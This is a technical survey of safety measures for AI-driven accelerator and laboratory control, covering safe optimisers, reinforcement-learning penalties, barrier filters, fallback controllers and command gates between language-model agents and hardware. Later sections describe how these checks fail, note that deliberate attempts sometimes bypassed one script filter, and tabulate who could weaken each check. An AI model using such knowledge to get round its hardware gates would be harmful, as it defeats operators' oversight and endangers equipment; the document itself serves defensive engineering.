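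Two recent projects on real accelerators kept the machine safe with simpler rules than a learned safe region. In *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kato and Mitsuka (2025) tuned the injection of particles into SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, while it was taking physics data. Their program searched a small region around the current setting, then moved the region to the best point it had found. It changed each of its three parameters in steps of only 0.0015 millimetres or milliradians.

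In 12 days of tests at SuperKEKB in November and December 2024, the program caused no beam aborts, although loss monitors near the particle detector could have triggered one at any time. If each day followed the standard procedure, the program tried at least 960 settings. Six of the 12 days brought improvements too large to be random variation. On the last day, the share of injected beam that the ring captured rose from 54.5% to 68.4%, and operators could then run one ring at a record current.

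*Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that adjusted seven voltage and phase settings on a linear accelerator at Los Alamos. The program's only safety measures were fixed ranges and step limits. It used Bayesian optimisation for the first 50 steps and then extremum seeking, which makes small oscillating changes and follows whatever improves the result. All six runs ended with beam losses 20% to 30% lower than at the start, but in some runs losses rose first.

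These results suggest that small steps from a good starting point provide much of the safety in practice. They don't show how much a learned limit would add, because neither project ran one for comparison. With small steps, the program may find only the best setting nearby and miss a better one farther away, but in the HIPA and SwissFEL tests the step limit did not noticeably worsen the final result.

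### Where learned limits fail

A sudden rise in losses, or loss cliff, is the most obvious problem for a model that assumes smoothness. Suppose the loss reading stays near 20 nA while a magnet's current changes, then jumps to several hundred when the edge of the beam reaches a collimator. After a few readings near 20 nA, the model predicts another with a very small standard deviation. Raising β barely helps, because it multiplies that standard deviation, which is close to zero. Kirschner and colleagues therefore choose ranges in which a change of less than 10% should have only a moderate effect. Choosing these ranges takes an expert who already knows roughly where the cliffs are.

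The Lipschitz method can handle a sudden rise in losses only if engineers know how steep the rise is. If losses can rise by 400 nA per ampere instead of 4, the permitted move in the earlier example shrinks from 2 amperes to 0.02, so the program remains safe but makes almost no progress.

A wrong kernel can cause a violation on the second measurement. If the lengthscale in the simple model is 50% of the range instead of 20%, the first safe region extends 8.3% of the range from the starting point instead of 3.3%, after the same single reading. In a synthetic example from Kirschner and colleagues, a long lengthscale led the program straight to an unsafe setting. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, also cites violations caused by wrong model parameters.

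Letting the program fit the lengthscale to its data doesn't solve this. As Lübsen and colleagues explain, the standard fitting method favours the least complex model that agrees with the measurements. If losses are flat around the starting point, the fit will suggest that they are flat further away too. This is a good reason to refit only after exploration has finished, as their algorithm does.

The shape of the kernel also matters. In one of the Los Alamos simulations, a kernel with a single lengthscale for all eight settings produced such large swings that the share of particles reaching the end of the accelerator fell below 30%. With a separate lengthscale for each setting, the lowest share was close to 70%.

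Drift makes old measurements misleading. A setting that gave 24 nA yesterday might give 32 nA today because the equipment has warmed up, but the uncertainty estimates of a standard Gaussian process do not grow as its data age. The original SafeOpt makes this worse because it never removes settings from the safe region. Kirschner and colleagues recalculate the region at every step, so a setting can be removed. They advise returning to an earlier safe point and restarting with a shorter lengthscale if no safe settings remain.

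Leon and colleagues measured how quickly data went out of date at Los Alamos. They trained models on data from the week, month or three months before live tuning began. Losses peaked at 6% above their starting level with one week of data, 13% and 17% with a month, and 23% with three months. Each model was run only once, so the exact figures may not be repeatable, but the peaks were higher with longer histories. At SuperKEKB, the best settings could change within a few hours.

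One remedy is to include time in the kernel, so that uncertainty about a setting grows as its last measurement ages. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) does this in a SafeOpt-type algorithm. A setting then drops out of the safe region unless the program checks it again or has recent data from nearby. However, the guarantee requires a known bound on the function's norm at every step, and the kernel must describe how fast the machine drifts. Such a kernel may account for a gradual change in temperature, but it will not account for the sudden failure of a power supply.

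No choice of kernel or β can protect against a hazard that the program does not measure. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) reports an early SwissFEL test that stayed within its safety limit, but one monitoring system was unavailable for technical reasons. The test therefore could not show whether there were dangers that only that system would have detected. Hassan and colleagues note that their steering program at TRIUMF does not monitor fluctuations in the ion source. If the source weakens during a trial, the program may wrongly attribute the effect to the magnet setting it has just tried.

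## Reinforcement learning with penalties, restricted actions and fallback controllers

A safe optimiser predicts the losses at each setting and rejects any setting where they might be too high before trying it. Reinforcement learning usually lacks this check. The algorithm scores an action only after the machine has responded, so a policy tends to learn where a limit is by crossing it.

### How a policy learns a limit

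One widely used algorithm, TD3, trains the policy together with two critics. A critic is a neural network that estimates the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. During training, TD3 adds random noise to the policy's actions to gather data on the alternatives, and it corrects both critics towards the same target:

target = reward + γ × (lower of the two critics' estimates for the next step)

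It then adjusts the policy towards actions that the critics rate highly. Using the lower estimate makes the policy less likely to favour actions that one critic overrates. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a typical value, an interlock 40 steps ahead counts for about two-thirds as much as an immediate one.

If tripping an interlock gives a large negative reward, the critics' ratings fall for actions that lead to a trip, and the policy becomes less likely to choose them. But learning this requires examples of trips, and each one is a real violation unless the training happens in a simulator.

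A limit learned this way is also hard to inspect. A safe optimiser applies an explicit limit, which engineers can tighten by changing one number. The policy that Haj Tahar and colleagues trained on the Injector 2 accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) has about 73,000 adjustable weights, and whatever it has learned about the limits is spread across them. Engineers would have to change the reward and retrain the policy to tighten a limit.

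A trained policy can stop exploring, whereas an optimiser tries unfamiliar settings every time it runs. Most of the policy's risky trials happen during training, which engineers can schedule for times when the beam is weak.

### The set-up at Injector 2

Injector 2 is a cyclotron, in which protons spiral outwards as they gain up to 72 mega-electronvolts of energy. The number of turns they make before leaving depends on the voltages of four accelerating cavities. Over 12 days in spring 2025, Haj Tahar and colleagues trained policies for 72, 73, 74, 89 and 60 turns. They used a weak beam of 20 microamperes for training, which carried about 1.4 kilowatts.

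At each step, the policy received 14 measurements and set 14 controls (13 coil currents and a cavity voltage). The measurements were the beam's phase (its timing relative to the accelerating voltage) at eight points, two loss readings, the extracted current, the estimated number of turns and two temperatures. The magnetic field normally took about a minute to settle after a change in the main coil's current. The team cut each step to ten seconds by briefly pushing that current past its target. Each tuning attempt lasted at most 40 steps, and a routine then reset the machine for the next one.

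The reward has three terms:

reward = beam term + coil term + interlock penalty

beam term = −½ × [tanh(phase error ÷ 10) + tanh(excess loss ÷ 30)]

coil term = −weight × average current in the correction coils

The phase error combines the errors at the eight points, with up to five times as much weight near the exit. The excess loss is how far the loss reading is above its best value, in nanoamperes (nA). The tanh function rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1. An excess loss of 30 nA lowers the reward by 0.38, which is far too much for an attempt to count as solved, since that requires a reward above −0.08.

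Because tanh levels off, the beam term is nearly the same for a bad loss and a disastrous one. Raising the excess loss from 90 to 900 nA changes the reward by less than 0.003. The interlock penalty therefore has to distinguish disastrous losses from bad ones, but it applies only after an interlock has tripped.

The interlocks in question were an extra layer that the team added on top of the accelerator's standard protection. It acted when a phase reading was invalid, when losses exceeded a threshold or when the extracted current differed from its nominal value by more than 20%. The response had two stages:

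1. The program returned to the last valid settings, with a small random change so that it would not keep repeating the same failure.
2. If the beam did not recover in the time allowed, the program stopped the policy and waited in a safe mode until the extracted current had been stable for at least 40 seconds.

The added layer let the program try to correct a mistake without shutting everything down. It depended on the same instruments as the policy, so a loss monitor stuck at a low reading could have given both false data. The standard protection remained in place in case the added layer failed.

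### Interlocks during training

Haj Tahar and colleagues counted a policy as converged once it solved every later attempt within ten steps.

| Turns | Active cavities | Starting point | Steps to converge | Interlocks | After convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 3 | From scratch | 535 (4.0 hours) | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | 3 | Pretrained on a model of the machine | 291 (2.3 hours) | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | 3 | Policy from 73 turns | 1,117 (5.8 hours) | 51 | 3 |
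| 89 | 2 | Disputed | 114 (0.9 hours) | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 | From scratch | 217 (2.1 hours) | 4 | 1 |

The penalty evidently had some effect. The 72-turn run triggered 18 interlocks in its first 535 steps and only three in the remaining 425. The policy did not learn to avoid interlocks entirely, although the noise that TD3 adds during training may explain some of the late ones.

The totals combine the added interlocks with trips of the standard protection, so the 51 interlocks at 74 turns do not mean that the hardware stopped the beam 51 times. With that caveat, the totals are useful for calculating how often an exploring AI relies on its protection.

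The 74-turn run is the most worrying because its policy had already learned to run the machine at 73 turns, yet it triggered more than twice as many interlocks as the 72-turn policy, which was trained from scratch. The constraint learned in one configuration transferred poorly to the next. The team did not train a policy from scratch at 74 turns, so we can't rule out that the configuration itself was harder, but operators had made the same change by hand in nine minutes and triggered three interlocks.

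Haj Tahar and colleagues describe the 89-turn run inconsistently. Their results table marks it as pretrained, but in the text they write that the pretrained policy learned slowly and erratically, while a policy trained from scratch converged in 114 steps without any interlocks. The table entry is probably a mistake, because they also conclude that pretraining hindered learning at 89 turns. If so, the count of zero interlocks comes from the better of two runs, and they give no count for the other.

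The zero is surprising because this configuration had given the operators the most trouble. But the operators had already set up the machine before the policy took over, and the run converged in 114 steps, so the policy had few chances to make mistakes. A single run cannot show that the configuration was safe for reinforcement learning.

### Overnight runs and stronger beams

The team then left trained policies in control overnight at 74, 89 and 60 turns, with no further learning and no added noise. The program occasionally disturbed the settings to imitate drift. Haj Tahar and colleagues report that no interlocks tripped on any of these nights.

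At 74 turns, however, beam losses rose gradually during the night. The reward stayed above −0.08 after each round of corrections, so by the formula the excess loss was then below about 5 nA. The rise was small, but nothing prompted the policy to correct it because the reward still counted as a success. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought losses back to near zero. For the other two nights, the team raised the threshold to −0.06, and losses stayed low.

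Finally, the team tested the 60-turn policy at currents up to 800 microamperes, 40 times its training current, without retraining it. At each current, the program disturbed the settings at random, and the policy restored the beam in at most five steps. At 300 microamperes, for example, it cut losses from 95 nA to 0.3 nA in three steps.

Haj Tahar and colleagues write that these tests triggered no interlocks, but also that the reset routine triggered some before the policy could act. Both statements can be true if the first counts only the policy's own actions. Above 300 microamperes, some random combinations that had been harmless at low current were unsafe. People then narrowed the range of allowed actions and reduced the largest permitted step.

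The policy thus handled the stronger beam better than the simple code around it did. Any program that can change the settings, including the routines that prepare the machine for a test, needs the same limits as the policy. The safe range of actions also depends on the beam current, and someone had to notice from the interlocks that the old range was too wide.

### Errors in the surrogate model

Pretraining moves some of the trial and error off the machine. At Injector 2, the team pretrained the policy on a surrogate, a neural network that imitated the accelerator. They trained the surrogate on about 27 million samples from more than 63 days of past operation. It accounted for about 99% of the variation in the eight phases on data not used in its training.

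That score is weak evidence of safety. The surrogate predicted only phases, not beam loss, so the policy could not learn from it which settings lose beam. Operators also avoid dangerous settings, so records of normal operation contain few of them. A surrogate can therefore be very accurate on those records but badly wrong at dangerous settings.

Haj Tahar and colleagues attribute the failure at 89 turns to a mismatch between the surrogate's data and the altered machine. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the data included a period in 2024 when the accelerator ran on the same type of cavities that were active at 89 turns. The number of active cavities alone is apparently not enough to tell whether a surrogate is valid.

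Reinforcement learning makes surrogate errors worse because the algorithm searches for actions with high predicted rewards. If the surrogate wrongly predicts low losses somewhere, training can lead the policy there. Anzalone describes a remedy from the FERMI laser in Italy, where researchers trained several models of the machine and used the differences between their predictions to decide when to stop training on simulated data. The remedy is partial because models trained on the same records can still make the same wrong prediction.

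Another approach is to vary the simulator. At ARES, a small accelerator in Hamburg, researchers gave every simulated attempt a different incoming beam and different magnet misalignments. The policy then worked on the real machine without further training. The ARES reward also doubled the penalty for any step that made the beam worse. The reward is based on the logarithm of the error, so with equal weights and no discounting, doubling the error in one step and halving it in the next would cancel out. With the doubled penalty, the two steps add up to a reward of −0.69. This discourages the policy from passing through bad settings on the way to good ones, but does not forbid it.

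A policy that suits the machine at first may not continue to do so. Anzalone reports that policies for an electron beamline at CERN needed more steps, or failed, when researchers tested them weeks or months after training, because the machine had drifted.

### Constraining the average cost

None of the accelerator deployments that Anzalone reviewed in a November 2026 survey has a formal safety guarantee. The survey recommends stronger methods from control theory and constrained learning, though each guarantees something narrower than the safety of the machine.

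Penalties are weak because a risky action can still raise the expected reward. Suppose an action improves the reward by 0.02 and triggering an interlock subtracts 10. The action still raises the reward on average if its chance of triggering an interlock is below 0.2%. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but it can also make it harder for the critics to learn the small differences in reward between a good beam and a mediocre one.

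Williams, Scheinker and colleagues (2023) show in *Experimental Safe Extremum Seeking for Accelerators* that the penalty weight is hard to choose. They simulated tuning six focusing magnets at the Los Alamos linear accelerator with a search method that penalized lost beam. Some weights let the program lose too much beam, and others gave a worse result. A weight of about 0.07 would have worked well, but finding it would have taken extra trials or prior knowledge of the system.

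Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the weight automatically. Engineers define a cost, such as beam loss, and a limit d:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The algorithm combines these into a single objective with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as the price of the cost:

objective = expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

After each round of training, it updates the price:

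new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

λ rises when the cost is above the limit, which makes the policy more cautious, and falls when the cost is below it, which gives beam performance more relative weight.

The limit d applies to the average loss per attempt. Suppose d is 10 nA, and a policy loses 5 nA in each of 99 attempts and 500 nA in one. The average is 9.95 nA, so the policy meets the constraint even though that one attempt might damage the machine. Anzalone suggests a measure that averages only the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of these attempts, that average would be 500 nA, and the policy would violate the constraint.

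If engineers count violations as the cost and set d to zero, λ can never fall, and the policy must still break the limit during training to discover it. Constrained learning therefore suits costs that accumulate, such as radiation or wear, better than a single event that must never happen.

*Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls* (Colen, Schram and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to a simulation of part of CEBAF, an electron accelerator in Virginia. The policy had to set 197 cavities to reduce heat, trips or both while keeping the total energy gain within 2 mega-electronvolts of 1,050.

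Ordinary TD3 had a penalty for the wrong energy in its reward. The new version learned a separate model of the energy and used it directly when adjusting the policy:

policy objective = critic's estimate − weight × penalty for the predicted energy

This gives the learning algorithm each cavity's effect on the energy, so it does not have to infer it from the overall score. Each version had eight trials per goal. Ordinary TD3 ended within the energy band in half of the trials when the goal was less heat, and in none for the other two goals. The new version succeeded in every trial with a neural network as the energy model, and in at least seven of eight for each goal with a simple equation. The equation has the advantage that operators can compare it with the known physics.

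The method is still a learned constraint. Early in training on a smaller version of the problem, the energy model was inaccurate and led the policy to worse settings. The limit also covered only energy, and when the goal was only to reduce heat, nothing in the objective discouraged trips. The neural-network version then settled on settings with 8.7 expected trips per hour, compared with 0.5 when the goal was fewer trips. Colen and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and Anzalone notes that the method, in a version published in 2026, has not yet run on the real machine.

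### Restricting each action

Another approach corrects each action before it reaches the machine. The simplest correction is clipping, which limits each control separately. Projection can also enforce combined limits by finding the closest action that satisfies every limit.

For example, suppose two steering magnets push the beam the same way, and their currents must not add up to more than 10 amperes. The policy outputs 8 and 6. Clipping each current at 10 amperes changes nothing, because both are already below that limit. Projection reduces them to 6 and 4, the nearest pair that adds up to 10. Projection enforces a hard limit if the policy cannot change the rule, but somebody has to know the rule in advance.

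Some rules concern the order of actions, such as never raising a magnet's current before its cooling is on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes "shields", which enforce such rules while a policy is still learning.

A control barrier function limits how quickly the machine may approach a boundary. It starts with a safety margin h, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For beam loss:

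h = loss limit − loss

The filter then requires:

rate of change of h ≥ −c × h

The constant c sets how fast the policy may use up the margin. The policy has plenty of freedom far from the limit, but at the limit h is zero and the margin may not shrink further. If the state starts out safe and the condition always holds, the state stays safe.

Suppose the limit is 30 nA, the loss is 20 nA and c is 0.1 per step. The margin is 10 nA, so the loss may rise by at most 1 nA in the next step. If the model predicts a rise of 4 nA per ampere, the policy may increase the magnet current by up to 0.25 amperes. At a loss of 29 nA, it could increase it by only 0.025 amperes.

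The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the beam is close to a point where losses climb steeply, and the true rise is 400 nA per ampere, the permitted change of 0.25 amperes raises the loss from 20 to 120 nA. The machine is then far over the limit even though the filter applied its rule correctly. The same can happen if the loss reading is late or the monitor is in the wrong place.

Williams and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on the real Los Alamos accelerator. Their program used extremum seeking. From the beam's response to small oscillating changes in the magnets, it estimates the slope of the quantity J that it wants to reduce and the slope of the safety margin h. The filter adds this correction to the planned move:

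correction = slope of h × max(0, slope of h · slope of J − c × h) ÷ |slope of h|²

The dot means multiplying the two slopes magnet by magnet and adding the results. If the planned move uses up the margin slowly enough, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the filter pushes the settings towards safety just enough to satisfy the condition.

The program controlled three steering magnets in the low-energy part of the machine and tried to increase the beam current downstream. The safety limit allowed about 0.5 milliamperes of beam to strike a collimator. Operators first tuned the magnets by hand, then detuned them and started the program. Within about 100 steps, it recovered the original beam and settled close to the safety limit.

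This is the closest to an exception to Anzalone's finding, but it did not use reinforcement learning. The accompanying theorem guarantees "practical safety", meaning that suitable settings of the algorithm can make violations as small as desired, but not necessarily zero, so Williams and colleagues recommend adding a margin to the limit. The test also started outside the safe region, so it is better evidence that the program can recover from an unsafe setting than that it never enters one. For catastrophic failures, the researchers rely on separate systems that turn off the beam if radiation spikes or too much beam is lost.

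### A simple controller that takes over

A fallback controller takes over from a policy completely, while a filter corrects the policy's actions one by one. The usual fallback design is called Simplex, and *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which can be a learned policy, normally runs the system. A simpler controller can keep the system safe, perhaps with worse performance. A decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, and switches to the simpler controller when necessary.

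The design assumes that the policy may do anything, so engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the decision module. This is much easier than verifying the policy's 73,000 weights. A second copy of the policy would be a poor fallback because it would have the same design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this reason for using different kinds of controller.

The difficult part is deciding when to switch. The simple controller can recover the system only from certain states, which engineers call its region of attraction. The switch has to happen while the system is still inside that region:

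use the policy if the system will still be recoverable at the next opportunity to switch; otherwise use the simple controller

Suppose a simple controller can recover a beam that is up to 3 millimetres off course. The beam can drift 0.4 millimetres between checks, and switching to the simple controller takes as long as the interval between checks. The decision module must then start the switch when the beam is 3 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.2 millimetres off course. If the estimate of the drift is too low, the simple controller may take over too late, even though it works as its designers proved.

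*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) stresses that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the system safer but restricts the policy more. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to ease this restriction for mobile robots by choosing between several simple controllers according to the situation. Their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults. They also warn that filters can cause chattering, in which the corrections rapidly switch back and forth. Chattering would be a problem for a magnet that takes a minute to settle.

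The first stage of the interlock added at Injector 2 resembled a fallback controller because it took control from the policy and returned to settings that had worked before. But the team had not proved that those settings would restore the beam from every state the policy might reach, and drift could make old settings unsuitable. The second stage covered cases where the first failed.

For most accelerators, the simplest dependable fallback is to turn off the beam. Haj Tahar and colleagues, however, have in mind an accelerator for a nuclear reactor that needs a proton beam to keep running. Such a reactor can tolerate far fewer and shorter interruptions than occur at today's powerful accelerators. If a cavity fails, the others must compensate within seconds; in earlier experiments at PSI, this took several minutes. A fallback controller for that accelerator would have to keep the beam both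 on and safe, and the Injector 2 campaign did not test one.

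## Checks between language-model agents and laboratory hardware

The policy that Haj Tahar and colleagues trained could change only 14 settings. A language-model agent, a program in which a language model writes code and calls software tools to complete a task, has no such built-in limit. The control system of the Advanced Light Source (ALS), an electron storage ring in California that supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations, has more than 230,000 channels, each a reading or a setting. An agent may also write a new program for every request, so engineers cannot test all its programs in advance. Instead, they put a command gate between the agent and the equipment.

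### One command through Osprey

Osprey is a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for running agents in accelerator control rooms. Hellert, Martino and colleagues report in *Status of Osprey* that seven US accelerator facilities had deployed it by May 2026. Osprey uses an external agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code, which a facility can replace without changing the checks around it.

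Suppose an operator asks for 0.5 amperes more in the horizontal corrector magnet of sector 3. Osprey's *Architecture Overview* traces this request step by step:

1. A helper agent searches a database for the exact name of the magnet's channel.
2. The main agent reads the present current, 1.2 amperes, and calculates the new value, 1.7 amperes.
3. The agent asks to write 1.7 amperes to the channel. Osprey first checks a master switch that can block all writes.
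4. Osprey looks up the channel in a database of limits, which gives the minimum, the maximum, the largest permitted step and whether the channel accepts writes at all.
5. The operator sees the channel and the new value, and approves or rejects the command.
6. Osprey sends the command to the control system and confirms that the magnet is at 1.7 amperes.

Longer tasks need a script, which passes through more checks. The language model only produces text, so the script has no effect until another program runs it. Before it runs, Osprey screens the code for risky patterns. Osprey's *Control System Integration* describes a search for the usual commands that write to a channel. A match can trigger human review, in which the operator approves, modifies or rejects the script.

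When the script runs, Osprey refuses to write to any channel that is not on its whitelist of permitted channels, or to write a value outside a channel's limits. *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control* (Hellert, 2026) adds limits on the rate of writes. The script runs in a container, an isolated software environment with only a controlled connection to the control system. Facilities can also set up separate gateways for reading and writing.

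The status paper puts the limit check after human approval, while the worked example puts it before. The order matters because the machine can change while the operator is deciding. If a colleague lowers the corrector to 0.8 amperes before approval, the approved command becomes a step of 0.9 amperes instead of 0.5. A careful facility might want both checks, since the later one can detect such a change and the earlier one saves the operator from reading commands that Osprey would refuse anyway.

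The limit check in step 4 covers only writes to a single channel, not scripts. Enforcing limits on scripts depends entirely on the check at run time, because a script can calculate its settings as it goes. Neither a text search nor an operator's review can always determine those values beforehand.

### The insertion-device experiment

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the ALS with insertion devices. These are magnet arrays that make the electrons emit X-rays, and changing the gap between the magnets can disturb the electron beam. In a single prompt, a user asked the agent to find each device's smallest and largest gap over the previous three days, move the device between them in both directions and measure the height of the beam at 30 points along the way. The purpose was to see whether the beam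 size at a given gap depended on the direction of movement.

The agent found the channels, retrieved the old data, wrote and ran the scan, and plotted the results, which showed no significant dependence on direction. The measurements took about an hour. Preparation took a few minutes, about a hundred times faster than the several hours an expert would need to write the scripts by hand.

The ALS requires an operator to approve all write access, but one script can contain many writes, so an operator who approves it is judging the code rather than each movement. The script here used 30 points in each direction and moved each device about 60 times. At six seconds per point (five to settle and one to measure), this took about six minutes per device.

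The experiment is good evidence that an agent can save time on an unusual task, but weaker evidence that the gate blocks unsafe commands. Hellert and colleagues report that the safety constraints held, but do not report any unsafe command that the gate had to refuse. The scan was also fairly safe by design, because the user had restricted it to gaps the machine had used in the past three days.

Other facilities have used Osprey for different tasks. At Fermilab, it compared logbook entries with live readings and found that an old explanation for a problem did not match the machine's configuration. At LCLS, it set up an optimiser, choosing the variables and their ranges from records of earlier runs, and improved the intensity of the X-ray pulses. Ranges chosen this way are learned constraints, so they still need fixed limits as a backup.

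### The protection beneath the gate

The Osprey papers say little about the machine protection beneath it. The status paper describes the checks on commands but no separate protection system. The paper on the insertion-device experiment says that the connection to the control system enforces the same safety constraints that apply to operators, but does not describe the interlocks.

Their position is clearer in *Agentic AI for User Facilities* (Hellert, Abramov and colleagues, 2026), the report of a January workshop with 100 participants. It lists machine protection among the requirements for current accelerator deployments and proposes judging success partly by "demonstrable separation between AI systems and hardware protection layers". Osprey's developers therefore appear to assume that a separate protection system exists, and each facility has to show that its own system is independent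 of Osprey.

A gate that checks commands can block one that would set a magnet to 50 amperes, but if it allows 1.7 amperes and the magnet's cooling fails an hour later, a separate system has to respond because there is no command to block. *Beamline Equipment Protection System (BLEPS)* describes the kind of equipment that handles such faults at the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, where another system protects people. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that runs a fixed control program, continuously compares water flow, vacuum pressure, temperatures and valve positions with their limits. When it finds a fault, it sends a request to close the beam shutters.

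In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on agents at the same facility and advise against relying on an agent to enforce any physical limit. If neither the control library nor the firmware (the software built into a device) enforces the limit, whoever writes the agent's tools must build it into them. They also want the operator to be able to override the agent immediately.

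### Simulating a script before running it

Checking each write to the hardware as it happens is difficult in an ion-trap laboratory, where electric fields hold single charged atoms and a script controls laser pulses with nanosecond timing. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) describes a system that checks the whole script before it runs.

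The agent submits its script to a filter, which first searches the code for forbidden constructs. A simulator on a separate computer then runs the script and records every operation it would perform, including laser frequencies and amplitudes, voltages and pulses. The filter compares each operation with the bounds operators have set for that device.

If everything is within bounds, the filter issues a digital token that authorises this exact request once. If any value is out of bounds, the filter blocks the script. If the script uses a device with no set bounds, or the simulation is inconclusive, the filter blocks the script until a person has reviewed it. No language model takes part in the automatic decision. Some actions always need a person's approval, such as turning off the field that holds the ions, which would cause the trap to lose all of them.

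Two pieces of equipment are off limits to the agent. One is a doser that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The simulator can represent it, but operators have marked it as denied, so any script that uses it fails the check. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It has a separate power supply on a separate link, and the agent has no interface to it. This protection is stronger because an error in the script, the bounds or the simulator cannot switch the oven on.

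With these restrictions, the agent wrote a full set of calibration programs and cooled the ions nearly to their lowest state of motion. Wang and colleagues tested the filter on a second system at the University of Maryland, where it approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts. If those scripts are typical, the true rate of false rejections is probably below 0.5%. False rejections can compromise safety as well as convenience, since false trips led staff at the Tevatron and the SPS to mask their protection. Deliberate attempts to bypass the filter sometimes succeeded, so Wang and colleagues claim that it protects against an agent's mistakes but not against a determined attacker.

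### Putting limits in the existing control software

A laboratory can also use the control application its operators already have. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote recipes for a machine in China that coats glass with alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon. Each pair of layers had to be 6.85 nanometres thick, to within 3%. The first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, mainly because carbon built up faster than the laboratory's records indicated. After the agent used the measurements to correct its recipe, the next two mirrors were within 2.3% and 0.8% of the target.

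The agent's access key let it read the machine's state and run recipes, but not command devices directly. The control application checks the key's permissions for every command and applies the same interlocks to the agent as to an operator at the control panel. A separate programmable logic controller runs the vacuum system, which the main computer can monitor but not command.

Penkov and colleagues recorded 16 defects during the campaign. They attribute none of them to the agent, although they list some poor decisions by the agent separately. Several would matter for safety on a more dangerous machine:

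- The power-supply readings were out of date, so the agent could not see that the supplies were delivering no voltage. A person at the machine noticed that there was no plasma and ordered the agent to stop.
- When a recipe paused because of a fault, the machine closed no valves and kept the gas flowing, because nobody had defined a safe state for a pause.
- One run finished normally without coating anything, because the operator had forgotten to load the glass and no sensor checked for it.

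The software's replies could also be misleading. A reply of "success" meant only that the application had accepted a command, which an interlock could still block. A request to abort returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the device's state after every command, although out-of-date readings would defeat that check too.

Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The long list of defects makes the account more credible, but nobody has tested the permissions against deliberate misuse.

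### Letting devices declare their limits

The Duke filter works only with ARTIQ, a control system for quantum-physics experiments, and the coating machine's limits are part of one company's control software. In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which is meant to work with any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic began developing it with the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia.

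Each device has a driver that translates simple commands such as "read temperature" or "set temperature" into instructions specific to that device. The driver also generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent can use this file to operate a device it has not encountered before. According to QuEra, a quantum-computing company that tested the standard, MHS enforces the declared limits, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the AI model.

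This approach keeps the limits with the device, so a laboratory doesn't have to rewrite them for every new agent, but someone still has to write them correctly the first time. Users describe their equipment in ordinary language and can have an agent interview them to fill in the details. A mistake in that conversation could end up in the driver. Anthropic plans further safety evaluations before it makes the standard open source, and it acknowledges that experts still need to oversee Claude because its spatial and physical reasoning is limited.

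### QuEra's lasers, with and without the agent

QuEra's experiments used an agent in two different ways. Its quantum computers need lasers that stay locked to an exact frequency. A disturbance can break the lock or cause a mode hop, in which the laser jumps to a stable but wrong wavelength and still looks locked. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct lock.

QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) reports that Claude, working through MHS on a test system worth about $0.7 million, wrote a program to restore the laser lock. The program succeeded in 695 of 700 trials, 100 for each of seven kinds of disturbance. Recovery took about 1 to 14 seconds. The five failures shared one cause in the test rig, and the program never reported success when the laser was at the wrong wavelength. It also recovered from all 43 spontaneous mode hops during the project.

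The agent wrote the finished program but takes no part in running it, so people can inspect the code, test it and know that the same code will run tomorrow. The 695 successes are evidence about that program, but they don't show that the agent would make good decisions if it controlled the laser directly.

In the second experiment, the agent did stay in the loop. It adjusted 12 feedback settings to reduce the laser's noise, which it measured after each change. Over about 12,500 evaluations, the laser never hopped to another mode. Some settings broke the lock, but the system detected each break and reverted. The final settings cut the noise by a factor of five and held the lock continuously for about 19 hours. At the earlier rate of 1.6 breaks per hour, QuEra would have expected about 30 breaks in that time.

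The company reported these figures itself. A lost lock wastes time but rarely damages equipment, so the agent could learn from failures that the safety limits allowed. An agent that steers a powerful beam cannot learn this way at settings where a single failure does damage.

### Hardware, firmware or software

The words "hardware interface" and "interlock" can suggest a physical circuit, but most of the checks in these systems are software.

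| Check | Form | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey's whitelist, limits and approval step | Software | Anyone who can edit the facility's configuration |
| Duke's simulation and device bounds | Software | Operators who set the bounds |
| Duke's oven | No interface for the agent | Anyone who adds one |
| Permissions and interlocks on the coating machine | Software in the control application | Anyone who can change its settings |
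| Vacuum control on the coating machine | Programmable logic controller | Anyone who can reprogram it |
| MHS device limits | Driver software | Whoever writes or edits the driver |
| Equipment protection at the Advanced Photon Source | Programmable logic controller with sensors | Anyone who can reprogram it |
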